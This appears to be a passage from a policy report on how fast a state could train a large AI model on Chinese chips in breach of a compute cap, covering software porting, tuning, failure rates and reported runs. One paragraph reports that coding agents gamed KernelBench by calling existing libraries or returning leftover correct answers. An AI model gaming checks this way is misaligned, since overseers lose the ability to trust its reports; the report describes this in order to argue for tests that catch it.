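Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 and has added kernels since. Huawei has worked on CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, since at least 2019, according to McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*. A communication library matters in a large run because each chip handles only part of the model or the data, and the chips have to combine their results at every training step.

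Huawei offers developers two options at the framework layer. They can rewrite the model in MindSpore, Huawei's own framework, or use torch_npu, an adapter that connects PyTorch to CANN and leaves most of the script unchanged. McMahon points out that torch_npu is not part of PyTorch's main code, and PyTorch's developers do not automatically test their changes against it, so an update to PyTorch can make it unstable.

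The top layer is needed because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Megatron-LM, which Nvidia's *Megatron-LM & Megatron Core* presents as a library for training at scale, splits the model and data across chips and schedules the exchanges between them. Huawei's equivalent, MindSpeed LLM, covers pretraining and fine-tuning and includes tools for preparing data and converting weights.

### One script, from Nvidia to Ascend

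Huawei's *Model Development and Migration* starts with a script that trains ResNet-50, an image classifier, on Nvidia chips. The developer installs the Ascend driver and CANN, adds two lines near the top of the script, and runs it.

Those lines load a migration tool. Python allows one piece of code to replace another's functions while a program is running, and the tool uses this to redirect calls meant for CUDA to their Ascend equivalents. For example, when the script sets up communication between chips and names NCCL, the tool substitutes HCCL. Huawei's *Automatic Migration* lists several cases where this fails or needs manual work:

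- If the script later checks that its communication library has the name "nccl", the developer has to change the word to "hccl" by hand.
- The tool disables torch.jit.script, a PyTorch function that compiles parts of a model ahead of time, because it conflicts with replacing functions during the run.
- The tool does not support channel_last, an alternative way of laying out image data in memory.
- The tool can conflict with other libraries that someone has already adapted to Ascend.
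- Some CUDA functions have no Ascend equivalent, and the script reports an error when it reaches one.

Missing functions take the most work. The developer can report them to the Ascend open-source community and wait, or write the missing kernel. In one old version of PyTorch, the developer can also run the operation on the CPU, which keeps the script running but leaves the AI chip idle during that operation.

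In Huawei's example, the port counts as successful once the script prints its progress and saves its weights. The script trains on made-up data, and its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is 7.1, then 15.6, then 7.7, while random guessing among 1,000 categories would give 6.9. The example therefore shows that the script runs, but it is no evidence that the model learns correctly or that the chip works at a reasonable speed.

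A script for a frontier language model is harder to port because its developers usually replace chains of basic operations with large fused kernels, written for one chip, that run faster. The most important of these kernels handle attention, which lets a model relate each token to the others, and mixture-of-experts routing, which sends each token to a small part of the model. A tool that swaps function names cannot translate the code inside these kernels.

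*AgenticCANN* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why CUDA code cannot be translated line by line into Ascend C, Huawei's language for writing kernels. CUDA programmers describe what many small threads should do, while Ascend C programmers direct the flow of data themselves. Suppose a kernel must process 100 million 16-bit numbers, or 200 megabytes. The chip's fast internal memory cannot hold that much, so the programmer cuts the data into tiles, loads one tile, computes on it, and writes the result back while the next tile loads. A mistake in the tile size or the order of these steps can stop the kernel from compiling or make it read the wrong memory.

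If the main computing cores of an Ascend chip do not support a number format, the work goes to a slower processor on the same chip. Zhou and colleagues describe a multiplication of 16-bit integers that ran there until the numbers were converted to 32 bits. A port can lose more when the original training script uses 8-bit numbers and the new chip has no 8-bit arithmetic. The script then loses the doubled speed that 8-bit numbers give on an H100, and it has to store and move twice as much data.

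### Checking the port against the original

Different chips rarely give identical answers, because they round numbers and order additions differently. Developers therefore check whether the differences are small enough. For example, *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei test of kernels written by AI, calculates a reference answer on an ordinary processor with 64-bit numbers, runs the new kernel on the same inputs, and compares every number in the two outputs.

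| Format of the kernel's output | Allowed average error | Allowed error on any one number |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 0.012% | 0.12% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.098% | 0.98% |
| 16-bit with a wider range (BF16) | 0.78% | 7.8% |

When the right answer is close to zero, a harmless rounding error can be a huge percentage of it. In those cases, Gao and colleagues instead count the errors and accept the kernel if it makes at most twice as many as an ordinary processor using the same format. They also test the kernel on infinities, extreme values and awkward input sizes, since a kernel tuned for convenient sizes can fail on others.

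Errors that pass this test can still accumulate across the thousands of kernels in one training step, so a careful team also compares whole models. It can load the same weights on both kinds of chip, feed in the same text and compare the loss. MindSpeed LLM helps by converting weights to and from a common public format. The team can then train a small model on each system and compare the results. *ForgeTrain*, discussed below, did this with a model of half a billion parameters.

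All of these comparisons need a trusted reference. A state that keeps a few Nvidia chips, or starts from a published model, has one. A state that has designed a new model and owns no Nvidia chips can check each kernel but has less to compare the whole system with.

### Why a correct port can be slow

Two correct kernels that process data in tiles can differ in speed. Suppose loading a tile takes 3 microseconds, computing on it takes 2, and writing back the result takes 1. A kernel that does these steps one after another needs 6 microseconds per tile, but one that loads the next tile while computing on the current one and writing back the previous result needs only 3, the time of the slowest step. Both give the same answers, so no accuracy test will reveal which is slower.

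Gao and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate the shortest possible time for each of their 1,060 test cases, assuming that every part of an Ascend 910B2 chip works at full speed at the same time. Data movement set the limit in 63% of cases, arithmetic on lists of numbers in 26%, and matrix multiplication in only 11%. A chip's advertised arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast many kernels can run on it. Transfers on this chip are fastest when the innermost dimension of the data is a multiple of 512 bytes, which is 256 numbers in a 16-bit format.

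Zhou and colleagues describe porting MobileNetV1-SSD, a small vision model, from an Nvidia A800 to Ascend. The direct port ran at 43% of the model's speed on the A800. On one chip, each training step took 73.2 milliseconds. The team cut this to 64.9 by stopping the software from recompiling kernels during the run, to 54.8 by removing points where the CPU and the AI chip waited for each other, and to 53.5 by replacing some general PyTorch functions with Ascend versions. On eight chips, a setting that crowded several processes onto the same CPU cores had nearly doubled the step time, and removing it brought the port to 90% of the speed on Nvidia.

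The gain was larger for PanGu-α, a language model with 100 billion parameters that the team trained on 128 Ascend chips. The baseline used Huawei's official settings, so it was not slow because of inexperienced users.

| Change, each added to the ones before | Hours to train on 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Official settings | 2,856 |
| Faster and fused kernels | 1,392 |
| Different division of the model among chips | 1,128 |
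| Computing and communicating at the same time | 984 |
| Combining small messages into larger ones | 936 |

By the formula for training FLOP, utilisation roughly tripled on the same chips, from about 23 to 68 trillion useful operations per second per chip. Replacing kernels gave most of the gain, but this made other delays matter more, so the team had to measure again after each change. They also found that computing and communicating at the same time can backfire, because the two compete for the chip's memory, which often slows computing by 20% to 40%.

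Much of the tuning did not involve kernels. Between January 2022 and December 2024, the Hermes team resolved 223 performance problems for more than 40 clients and studied 135 of them in detail. The ordinary processors that prepare work for the AI chips caused 37.0% of these 135 cases, computation on the chips caused 31.9%, communication 17.0%, reading data 8.9%, and poor overlap between tasks 5.2%. In one case, someone had installed a monitoring program on the wrong machine, where it used the equivalent of 40 full cores. Removing it cut the average step from 444 to 375 milliseconds.

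Zhou and colleagues write that most fixes for processor, overlap and communication problems would also work on other chips. The exceptions are problems tied to the chip's design, such as unsupported formats and the 512-byte rule for exchanges between Ascend chips. Engineers can therefore learn part of this work on any large cluster.

### How long a port takes

The 135 cases took three years, but the team was helping many clients with many models, so a single port would not necessarily take that long. The work also produced a set of rules, which Huawei has built into a tool that reads measurements from a slow run and suggests fixes, so later teams start with that knowledge.

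In August 2026, the *South China Morning Post* asked Chinese developers why they still train mainly on Nvidia chips. VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển, ngành AI Trung Quốc vẫn khó rời*, a Vietnamese account of the article, gives their estimates. James Wang, who develops models at a research institute in Shanghai, said that moving existing work to Ascend would cost his team at least 50% more time and money. An engineer in Beijing who moves language models to Ascend gave separate figures for two kinds of model:

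| Model | Engineers | Extra time compared with Nvidia | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model such as DeepSeek's, or a version distilled from one | 2 to 3 | About a month | 2 to 3 engineer-months |
| New model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | About 10 | More than six months | More than 60 engineer-months |

The engineer attributes the difference to existing tools. Others have already adapted DeepSeek's designs to Ascend, but Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights without its training code. A state that had Moonshot's cooperation would have the code, so it would probably need less than six months. It could also avoid most of the work by choosing a design that already runs on its chips.

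If Wang's 50% is mostly the labour of rewriting code, a state can do that work before a breakout. If it reflects slower training after the port is finished, the slowdown recurs in every run. The 165-day run used as an example earlier would then take about 248 days, the same as if utilisation fell from 35% to 23%. The published estimate does not separate these two effects, and both probably contribute.

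These estimates come from two individuals, and others also point to a few weeks or months. Tom's Hardware's *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls* reports that a company that switches can expect about three months of disruption, and that later deployments are much easier. *Closed in Code*, from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, summarises more optimistic reports in the Chinese press. They say that CANN covered less than 30% of the operations that developers needed in early 2024 and now covers 80% to 90%. One team said that a migration now takes a week instead of months, and that it had reached 65% utilisation, about double its figure 18 months earlier.

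At 65%, the example run would finish in 89 days. But 65% would be high for any chip, and the newsletter gives neither the size of the model nor the number of chips. It also gives two inconsistent periods for the improvement in CANN, one starting in early 2024 and the other lasting eight months. These figures show that porting has become easier, but a planner should not use them to predict the speed of a frontier run.

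McMahon quotes an earlier complaint from a developer who spent six months on Ascend 910B chips, could rarely find solutions online, and needed Huawei's own engineers for some problems. She also cites *Financial Times* reporting that Huawei sent teams to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to rewrite their CUDA code. Even with Huawei's help, a port can fail. DeepSeek reportedly ran into unstable performance and slow links between chips when it tried to train a model on Ascend. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* still describes the software for Chinese chips as unreliable and poorly documented, and expects training on them to cost developers more.

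### Other makers' chips

Huawei's rivals have published much less about how much work porting takes. They mostly announce that a model runs on their chip, which is a weak claim given the ResNet-50 example.

gentic.news' *China's AI Chip Breakthrough* relays a claim by the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads that its MTT S5000 can handle Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models from training through to use. Luke James, writing for Tom's Hardware, reported that a DeepSeek release supported chips from Cambricon and Hygon as well as Ascend from its first day. Neither report measures a large training run. The gap between training a model and running it is important here, because a finished model is much easier to move. DeepSeek optimised its model of April 2026 to run on Huawei chips but still trained it on Nvidia ones, according to industry sources quoted in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia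 as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*.

Baidu has gone further, adding support for its Kunlun chips to a training library built on Nvidia's Megatron-LM, according to its *About LoongForge* (2026). Its chip company, Kunlunxin, also has a translation layer that runs CUDA code directly, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. Translation could save much of the rewriting, although kernels tuned for Nvidia's memory may run poorly on another chip. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, as The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reported in November.

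Outside China, Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPU chips, with its own software. This shows that a mature alternative to CUDA is possible, but Google developed the chips, software and models together over about a decade, so its experience is weak evidence of how long an outsider would need. AMD has a CUDA alternative called ROCm. It also makes NPUs, small AI processors that differ from its data-centre chips. Gao and colleagues cite a test of 102 NPU kernels in which code written by leading language models averaged only about 10% on a measure of how well it used the chip's vector units.

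Each Chinese chipmaker has its own kernels and communication library, so porting work done for one maker's chips does not carry over to another's. A state with chips from several makers would need to port the software separately for each, or it could leave some chips out of the main run and use them for work that needs less tuning, such as rewriting web pages into synthetic data.

### Whether coding agents have shortened porting

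A coding agent is an AI system that writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, described using agents to move its 535,496 lines to the programming language Rust in 11 days. That is about 49,000 lines a day, far more than a human team could rewrite. Porting training software is similar in that the original program shows what the new one has to do. It is harder because the new program has to be fast as well as correct, every speed measurement requires time on the target chip, and far less public code exists for Ascend than for common programming languages.

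Language models struggle to write Ascend kernels, and *AscendCraft* (2026) names the shortage of public code as one of the main obstacles, along with strict rules about memory and timing. Qiu and colleagues report that the only kernels ordinary language models could write that compiled were of the simplest kind, which applies the same calculation to each number separately. They then gave agents a structured guide to Ascend programming, with rules, tiling formulas and working examples, and tested them on six kernels. The agents succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts at the simpler kernels and 56% of attempts at a fused kernel, but failed every time on a kernel that stretches a small list of numbers to match a larger one. They used two DeepSeek models, which are not the strongest available, so better models might already do more.

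Other results that Gao and colleagues collect support the same conclusion. One system raised the share of correct Ascend kernels from 11% to 83% by storing what it learned from earlier attempts. Another made 127 existing Huawei kernels 1.19 times faster on average. These gains are useful, but the tests cover single kernels. A kernel that works when tested alone may still compete with others for memory or delay communication between chips.

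*ForgeTrain* (2026) comes closest to a complete port. The team behind China's MiniCPM models built automatic tests for correctness and speed, and an agent then wrote a complete training framework from scratch. The team repeated this for seven combinations of model and hardware, on two makes of chip, and each time the new framework's utilisation was higher than the human-written one's, by 4.7% to 33.2%. The agent could tailor its code to one model, while a general library such as Megatron-LM has to support dozens. On Ascend chips, the framework trained a model with 130 million parameters from start to finish.

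A trillion-parameter model is more than 7,000 times larger than that. The ForgeTrain developers say they have not yet shown that the method works for larger models or that anyone can maintain the code over time. Most of the difficulties of a frontier port, such as splitting a model over thousands of chips and recovering from failures, do not arise at this size.

Company claims need similar care. The Shenzhen start-up behind an agent called KernelCAT says the agent moved a DeepSeek model to Ascend in 38 minutes, a job its engineers say used to take weeks or months. According to *SZ-developed AI tool adapts large model to Huawei chip in 38 minutes* (Wei, 2026), the agent prepared the model for use and checked its outputs, but did not train it.

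Agents can also cheat. Some programs submitted to KernelBench, a test of code written for Nvidia chips, called an existing library instead of doing the work, or did nothing and returned memory that still held the correct answer. A team that used agents to port its software would need tests that catch this, so the automatic tests in projects such as ForgeTrain are as important as the agent.

Agents have probably cut the time for writing kernels and adapting familiar models from months to weeks or less. There is much less evidence that they speed up large-scale tuning. They shorten breakout time mainly for states that have not already ported their software.

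### What a state can prepare and store

A state can do nearly all of the porting before it decides to leave the cap. Engineers can test kernels on a single chip and tune the training library on a hundred or so. At PanGu-α's final speed, 100 training steps on 128 chips use about 2.3×10^19 FLOP, or 0.2% of the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A team could therefore run hundreds of separate trials, each far below that threshold, although the 128 chips would probably have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Post-training software has to be ported separately, and Huawei already maintains an Ascend version of slime, a reinforcement learning library.

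A stored port of the training software goes out of date faster than a stored corpus. Gao and colleagues write that each new family of models brings new kinds of attention and routing that developers must adapt to Ascend, and that new low-precision number formats add to the work. They argue that people writing kernels by hand cannot keep up. Each new chip generation also requires more porting work, because memory sizes and processing units change, which alters the best way to cut data into tiles. Huawei said it planned to release a new training chip in 2026, according to The Business Times, and DeepSeek was still moving its libraries from CUDA to CANN late that year.

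However, the state controls much of this ageing. Breakout by definition uses chips the state already holds, so it knows which ones the port has to support. It can freeze the model design and keep copies of the versions of PyTorch and CANN that worked. The resulting model is less efficient, because it misses some of the yearly improvement in methods. If porting to a make of chip takes months the first time but only weeks the second, a small permanent team could probably keep the port up to date as new chips join the fleet.

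A stored port is least reliable at full scale. When Zhou and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model on 9,000 Ascend chips, speed averaged about 53 trillion operations per second per chip but sometimes dropped to 14 for several steps. Python's routine for freeing unused memory caused the drops by running at different times on different machines, which left the other chips waiting. On a cluster of 18,000 chips, the average was 85 trillion operations per second, but some chips reached only 10. The team raised the average to 101 by repairing four network links, removing 30 faulty machines and no longer writing logs to remote storage.

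A state can find some of these faults in a short rehearsal. If each training step takes 30 seconds, 400 steps on 100,000 H100e at 35% utilisation take a little over three hours and use about 4×10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, a state could run such a rehearsal only with inspectors watching, unless it broke the rules before the real run.

A state could also leave some tuning until the run has begun. The Hermes team fixed the memory problem on the 9,000-chip run and then continued from a saved copy of the model. Suppose a state starts with a correct port that reaches only 20% utilisation, and spends the first 30 days of the run raising it to 35%. It would finish the example run in about 178 days. If it did that tuning before starting, the tuning and the run would take 195 days in total. The state would still have to fix any errors that corrupt the model before the run starts, but it could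 speed up a slow port while the chips are training.

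## Large training runs completed and failed on Chinese chips

Short trials on a few hundred chips catch most wrong kernels and slow settings, but they cannot show that a port will survive months of pretraining on tens of thousands. Announcements about Chinese chips often leave it unclear which of these a developer has achieved. For breakout time, it helps to separate three states of readiness:

- **Code that runs.** The software completes some training steps, accurately and at a reasonable speed.
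- **Code that has completed a run.** The software has trained a model on its whole corpus and recovered from whatever broke on the way.
- **Code proven at breakout scale.** The software has completed a run with about as many chips, and about as much computation, as the breakout would need.

*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a training library for Ascend. Its developers trained a model with 505 billion parameters on 384 Ascend 910C cards and measured 21 steps of about 7.5 seconds each, at a steady speed and 19.1% utilisation. This shows that the code runs, but the measurement lasted under three minutes, and at that speed the 384 cards would need more than two and a half years to process 35 trillion tokens. The developers claim only that the model trained stably over those steps.

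Fewer large training runs are documented on other makers' chips. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 Hygon accelerators, equivalent to about 44 H100s. Its developers needed the server maker's engineers to adapt the software. A Huawei-led team has post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models* points out that this does not show the chips can pretrain such a model.

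### Faults that appear only at scale

The chips in a large run combine their results at every step, so one late chip delays all of them. If each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being late in any step, about 0.5% of steps are late with 512 chips, 8% with 8,192 and 63% with 100,000.

China Telecom, a state-owned operator that trains its models on Ascend, has measured this effect twice. Its engineers reserved some processor cores for training so that background programs could not interrupt it. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that this raised speed by 1–2% on 512 cards and by 5–10% on 8,192. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 1–2% in small trials and 10–15% in large ones. A team that tested only on the small cluster could reasonably have decided the problem was not worth fixing.

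Liu and colleagues also found that Ascend chips lower their clock speed to save power when tasks are very short, which slowed training because mixture-of-experts models produce many short tasks. Changing this rule in the firmware, the software built into the chip, made training 25–30% faster on 4,096 chips. About a third of the report's authors work for Huawei, and a customer without Huawei's help might not have been able to change the firmware.

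Chips, cables, memory and power supplies also break outright. A single failure can stop the run or leave thousands of chips waiting for a message that never arrives, until the software detects the fault and restarts the job.

Silent numerical errors are harder to handle because a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting a problem. That number then enters the average that updates every copy of the model. Software can catch the error only by checking for it, for example by repeating a calculation or comparing copies of the weights that should be identical. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, covers ways of detecting such errors.

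A corrupted calculation can also cause a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss, which normally falls slowly. Unusual data, an update that is too large, or a number too big for its format can cause one too. Many spikes fade within a few steps. If one does not, the engineers have to return to a copy of the model saved before the jump, which is called a rollback. They then skip the data that caused the trouble or make smaller updates, and repeat the lost work.

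### Checkpoints and published failure rates

The saved copies are called checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes time on repeating the steps lost in a failure. If each save takes s minutes, the interval between saves is i, failures come every m minutes on average and a restart takes r minutes, then

share of time lost ≈ s/i + i/(2m) + r/m

The loss is smallest when i = √(2sm).

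Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models has the best-known failure rates. Over 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, one every 3.1 hours. This works out to one per 51,000 chip-hours, close to the 50,000 used as an illustration earlier in this report. Meta blamed confirmed or suspected hardware faults for about 78% of the interruptions, and silent errors for six of the 419. The table applies Meta's rate to clusters of other sizes, assuming a save takes 30 seconds and a restart five minutes.

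| Chips | Time between interruptions | Best interval between checkpoints | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.2 hours | 19 minutes | 7% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 10% |
| 50,000 | 1 hour | 8 minutes | 21% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 35% |

The second row agrees with Meta's own result of more than 90% effective training time. The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for a skilled team, which can save checkpoints without pausing the run and swap in a spare machine without restarting everything. A team needs those techniques because restart software that wastes a tenth of the time on 16,384 chips would waste about a third on 100,000.

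Failure rates for Ascend could be higher or lower. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) notes that China Telecom has not shared failure rates for its TeleChat3 models, and the company's two technical reports give none.

### What a shakedown run can find

Engineers usually work up to a full-size run in stages. Liu and colleagues first compare a tiny model on one chip with the original, then add chips, parameters and ways of dividing the model until a difference appears. Before one run on thousands of chips, the loss on the new hardware diverged from that on the old. The first loss value matched, so the fault was not in the forward calculation. The team compared saved intermediate results and found that the two frameworks applied weight decay, a small shrinking of the weights at each step, differently. Without the comparison, they might have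 spent weeks training a worse model.

China Telecom followed similar stages for its next model, with a first validation on 512 cards, performance studies on 1,024 chips and the real run on 8,192 cards. It made the largest software changes at the middle stage. Better ways of dividing the model and updating its weights cut the time per step from 36.4 seconds to 28.9.

Some tuning needs the full cluster. Engineers have to choose how to divide a model among the chips, and Liu and colleagues write that this used to take about seven days for each model and cluster, with hour-long tests on thousands of chips. They replaced most of the tests with a program that estimates each option's speed and memory use. The program cut the work to half a day, and on 4,096 chips the option it chose ran as fast as the experts' best.

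A shakedown run can find only the faults that occur during the run. If a fault appears every T hours on average, a test of t hours has a 1 − e^(−t/T) chance of including it. The MIRI draft would limit any test on 100,000 H100e to about eight hours. At Meta's rate, eight hours would bring about 16 interruptions, enough to test the restart software thoroughly. Silent errors would occur about every 35 hours, so the test would have only a 20% chance of including one. For a fault that appears once a week, the chance would be 5%.

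To be 95% sure of encountering a silent error, the state would have to run for about 106 hours and use 1.3×10^25 FLOP, 13 times the prohibited amount. Using fewer chips would not help, since the number of these errors depends on total chip-hours. Engineers can partly get round this by causing faults on purpose during a short run, for example by switching off a machine or altering a number in memory. They can also test each chip on calculations with known answers, which is not training, but neither method finds faults that nobody has thought of.

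### DeepSeek's failed run on Ascend

The best-known failure on Chinese chips was by DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarises an August 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 in January 2025. According to the report, DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend but ran into persistent technical problems and never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training, kept Ascend for the lighter work of running finished models, and missed its planned May launch of R2.

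The public account does not identify what broke, beyond general complaints about stability, software and slow links between chips. The model's design may also have contributed. DeepSeek had trained its earlier V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers, which the Ascend 910C does not support natively.

Huawei, at least, could do large training runs on Ascend chips by then. *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Zhou et al., 2023) describes how Huawei trained a model with 1.085 trillion parameters on them two years earlier. In May 2025, the month in which R2 was due, Huawei published *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), on how to train a large mixture-of-experts model on Ascend. The most likely explanation for DeepSeek's failure is that it could not transfer its experience with Nvidia chips to Ascend within a few months, even with Huawei's help and official encouragement.

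DeepSeek lost months but still trained its model because it had Nvidia chips to fall back on. A state that broke out with only Chinese chips would have to keep repairing the software port, which would give the rest of the world time to respond.

### Runs that developers report as complete

Since late 2025, three Chinese developers have reported complete pretraining runs on domestic chips. The FLOP figures in the table use the formula from the first section (6 × active parameters × tokens), so they exclude experiments, repeated steps and post-training.

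| Model | Developer and date | Chips | Parameters, active / total (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Duration | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openPangu-R-72B | Huawei, December 2025 | Ascend | 15 / 74 | 24 | Not found | 2×10^24 |
| TeleChat3-105B | China Telecom, January 2026 | Ascend 910B | 4.7 / 105 | 15 | Not found | 4×10^23 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan, June 2026 | Over 50,000, make unnamed | 48 / 1,600 | Over 35 | Over a month | 1×10^25 |
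| openPangu-2.0-Pro | Huawei, July 2026 | Ascend 910B | 18 / 505 | 35 (assumed) | Not found | 4×10^24 |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom, November 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | 17 / 285 | 15–35 (assumed) | Not found | 1.5–3.6×10^24 |

Nearly everything in the table comes from the developers. A model's weights do not show which chips it was trained on, so releasing them does not prove the developer's claim about the chips. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) treats Huawei's statement that it used no Nvidia chips for openPangu-2.0-Pro as not yet validated.

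Total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation a training run used. Huawei's *openPangu-R-72B-2512* has the fewest parameters in the table, but Huawei trained it with about five times as much computation as China Telecom used for TeleChat3-105B. That comparison assumes that TeleChat3-105B was trained on all 15 trillion tokens that RCR Wireless reports for the whole series. Liu and colleagues also mention successfully training a model with more than a trillion parameters on 8,192 chips, but without a token count, readers cannot tell whether that was a full run or a long trial.

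The two openPangu models and Xing4.1-Preview have similar numbers of active parameters. AI-Radar's *Huawei Launches openPangu 2.0* gives the figures for openPangu-2.0-Pro, and the 35 trillion tokens in the table are an assumption based on other recent Chinese models. China Telecom has not published a token count for Xing4.1-Preview, so its range runs from the length of the company's previous run to 35 trillion tokens.

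LongCat-2.0 is the largest run, and its details are the hardest to confirm. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* says the whole run used "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of closely linked AI chips, but doesn't name the make. Many people infer that the chips were Ascend 910Cs. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* reports that Meituan claims to have used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. However, xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says that Meituan's official material gives no number and that the figure comes from Chinese media and guesswork. Tabbit's summary of Meituan's technical blog says the run lasted "more than a month".

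Meituan also says that the run had no rollbacks and no unrecoverable loss spikes. Some failures must still have occurred, because a month on 50,000 chips is 36 million chip-hours, and Meta's rate would produce about 700 interruptions over that many chip-hours. The claim probably means that the automatic restarts worked and that the engineers never had to discard a damaged model, which would still be impressive.

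### Whether China's port is finished

There is now a fairly strong case that the port to Chinese chips is finished. Three developers have reported complete training runs, on two generations of Ascend and with several model designs. The largest run used about ten times the computation that the MIRI draft would prohibit. The resulting model was also competitive at release. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that it beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on one difficult programming test, though not Anthropic's best models. If a breakout means training a model somewhat above the cap, China has already done the equivalent, and the port would add little or nothing to breakout time.

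A breakout aimed at the frontier would need a much larger run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, the same as this report's example of a large run. That is about 50 times the compute used for LongCat-2.0, 130 times that for openPangu-2.0-Pro and 1,200 times that for TeleChat3. No Chinese developer has reported a run of that size on domestic chips, so the port is unproven at this scale.

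The shortfall could be due more to a lack of chips than to weak software. According to AI-Radar, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, linked the design of openPangu-2.0-Pro to Huawei's need to reserve much of its computing power for other Chinese companies. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số* reports that China Telecom is already training trillion-parameter models on Ascend. With more chips, these teams might attempt larger runs and succeed. But a state that had just acquired the chips would still be running its software at that scale for the first time.

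Utilisation is also uncertain, and the published figures are consistent with either a poor or an excellent port to Ascend chips. The figures in *HyperParallel-FSDP* imply a peak of about 700 trillion operations per second for an Ascend 910C card. If training LongCat-2.0 occupied 50,000 of these cards for a month, each card averaged about 78 trillion useful operations per second, or 11% of its peak. But Meituan's model card lists only "millions" of chip-hours, and a total of 10 million would put utilisation at about 40%.

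On 50,000 such cards, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take over four years at 11% utilization and about 14 months at 40%. At the 19.1% measured in *HyperParallel-FSDP*, the state would need about 260,000 cards to finish in 165 days, five times the largest cluster anyone has reported using. China Telecom's trials of its 285-billion-parameter model were slower still, but they used very long documents, and the FLOP formula leaves out some of the work these require.

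Failures may be more common than the published record suggests, because developers have more reason to announce a finished model than an abandoned run. R2's failure became public through a newspaper. The five reported successes and one reported failure therefore don't give a reliable success rate, and outsiders don't know how many attempts came before each success.

The successful teams had also practised for years. Huawei makes the chips and had trained a trillion-parameter model on them by 2023. China Telecom developed several generations of TeleChat with Huawei's support before Xing4.1-Preview, and it reused its earlier fix for background programs in the new run. Meituan's team has existed since 2023.

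The evidence suggests that a handful of teams have finished porting their training software to Chinese chips for runs of up to about 10^25 FLOP. For a frontier run, China would probably need some weeks to test and tune the software on its full fleet of chips, though it could do part of the tuning during training. There would also be a real chance of a serious fault later on, but inspectors could not count on one.

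### States without experienced teams

A state that bought or seized a large stock of Chinese chips could copy much of the software. China Telecom says it has openly released its TeleChat3 models and training infrastructure, and the reports discussed here describe many of the fixes, which would help the state avoid repeating some mistakes. The state would still need engineers who can tell within an hour whether a stalled run has a bad cable, a bug in the communication library or an unsuitable setting, because each wrong guess leaves the whole fleet idle.

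DeepSeek's experience suggests that skill on Nvidia chips and help from Huawei are not enough to close this gap in a few months. Over a year after the failed run, DeepSeek was still pretraining on Nvidia chips, though it may have preferred the better hardware. Meituan's team took about three years from its founding to LongCat-2.0, but it was also learning to build language models in general. A state with good engineers but no experience training on these chips should probably expect several months of failed or slow runs, and possibly more than a year, before it could rely on a large run to succeed. Borrowing an experienced team would shorten this more than using published code.

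China could do some of that learning before it broke out. TeleChat3-105B used less than half the training computation at which the MIRI draft's prohibition begins, so a team could legally carry out a similar run with approval and monitoring. The draft would make experience with larger runs much harder to gain or keep. At about 20% utilisation, 50,000 Ascend 910C cards reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in roughly 40 hours, so no team could lawfully train one model on a cluster of that size for even two days. After five or ten years of such a cap, China's engineers would still have their code and notes, but few of them would have recently kept a run of that size going for months.

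## Preparing post-training before the base model exists

Post-training comes after pretraining, so any post-training work that needs the finished base model adds directly to breakout time. How much work that is depends on what each stage involves.

### The stages in order

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect worked examples, each a request with a good response, and train the model to predict the response token by token, as in pretraining. These sets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used about 10,000 examples to train two of DeepSeek's V4 models to write programs that solve planning problems, such as scheduling and transport.

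Checking the examples was harder than producing them. The team used one language model to repair each example and another to check the repair. The second model rejected 826 examples that the first had approved, and running the code eliminated another 293, leaving 8,881. In one transport problem, the first model had changed a delivery cost from 2 to 3 in the text but not in the code.

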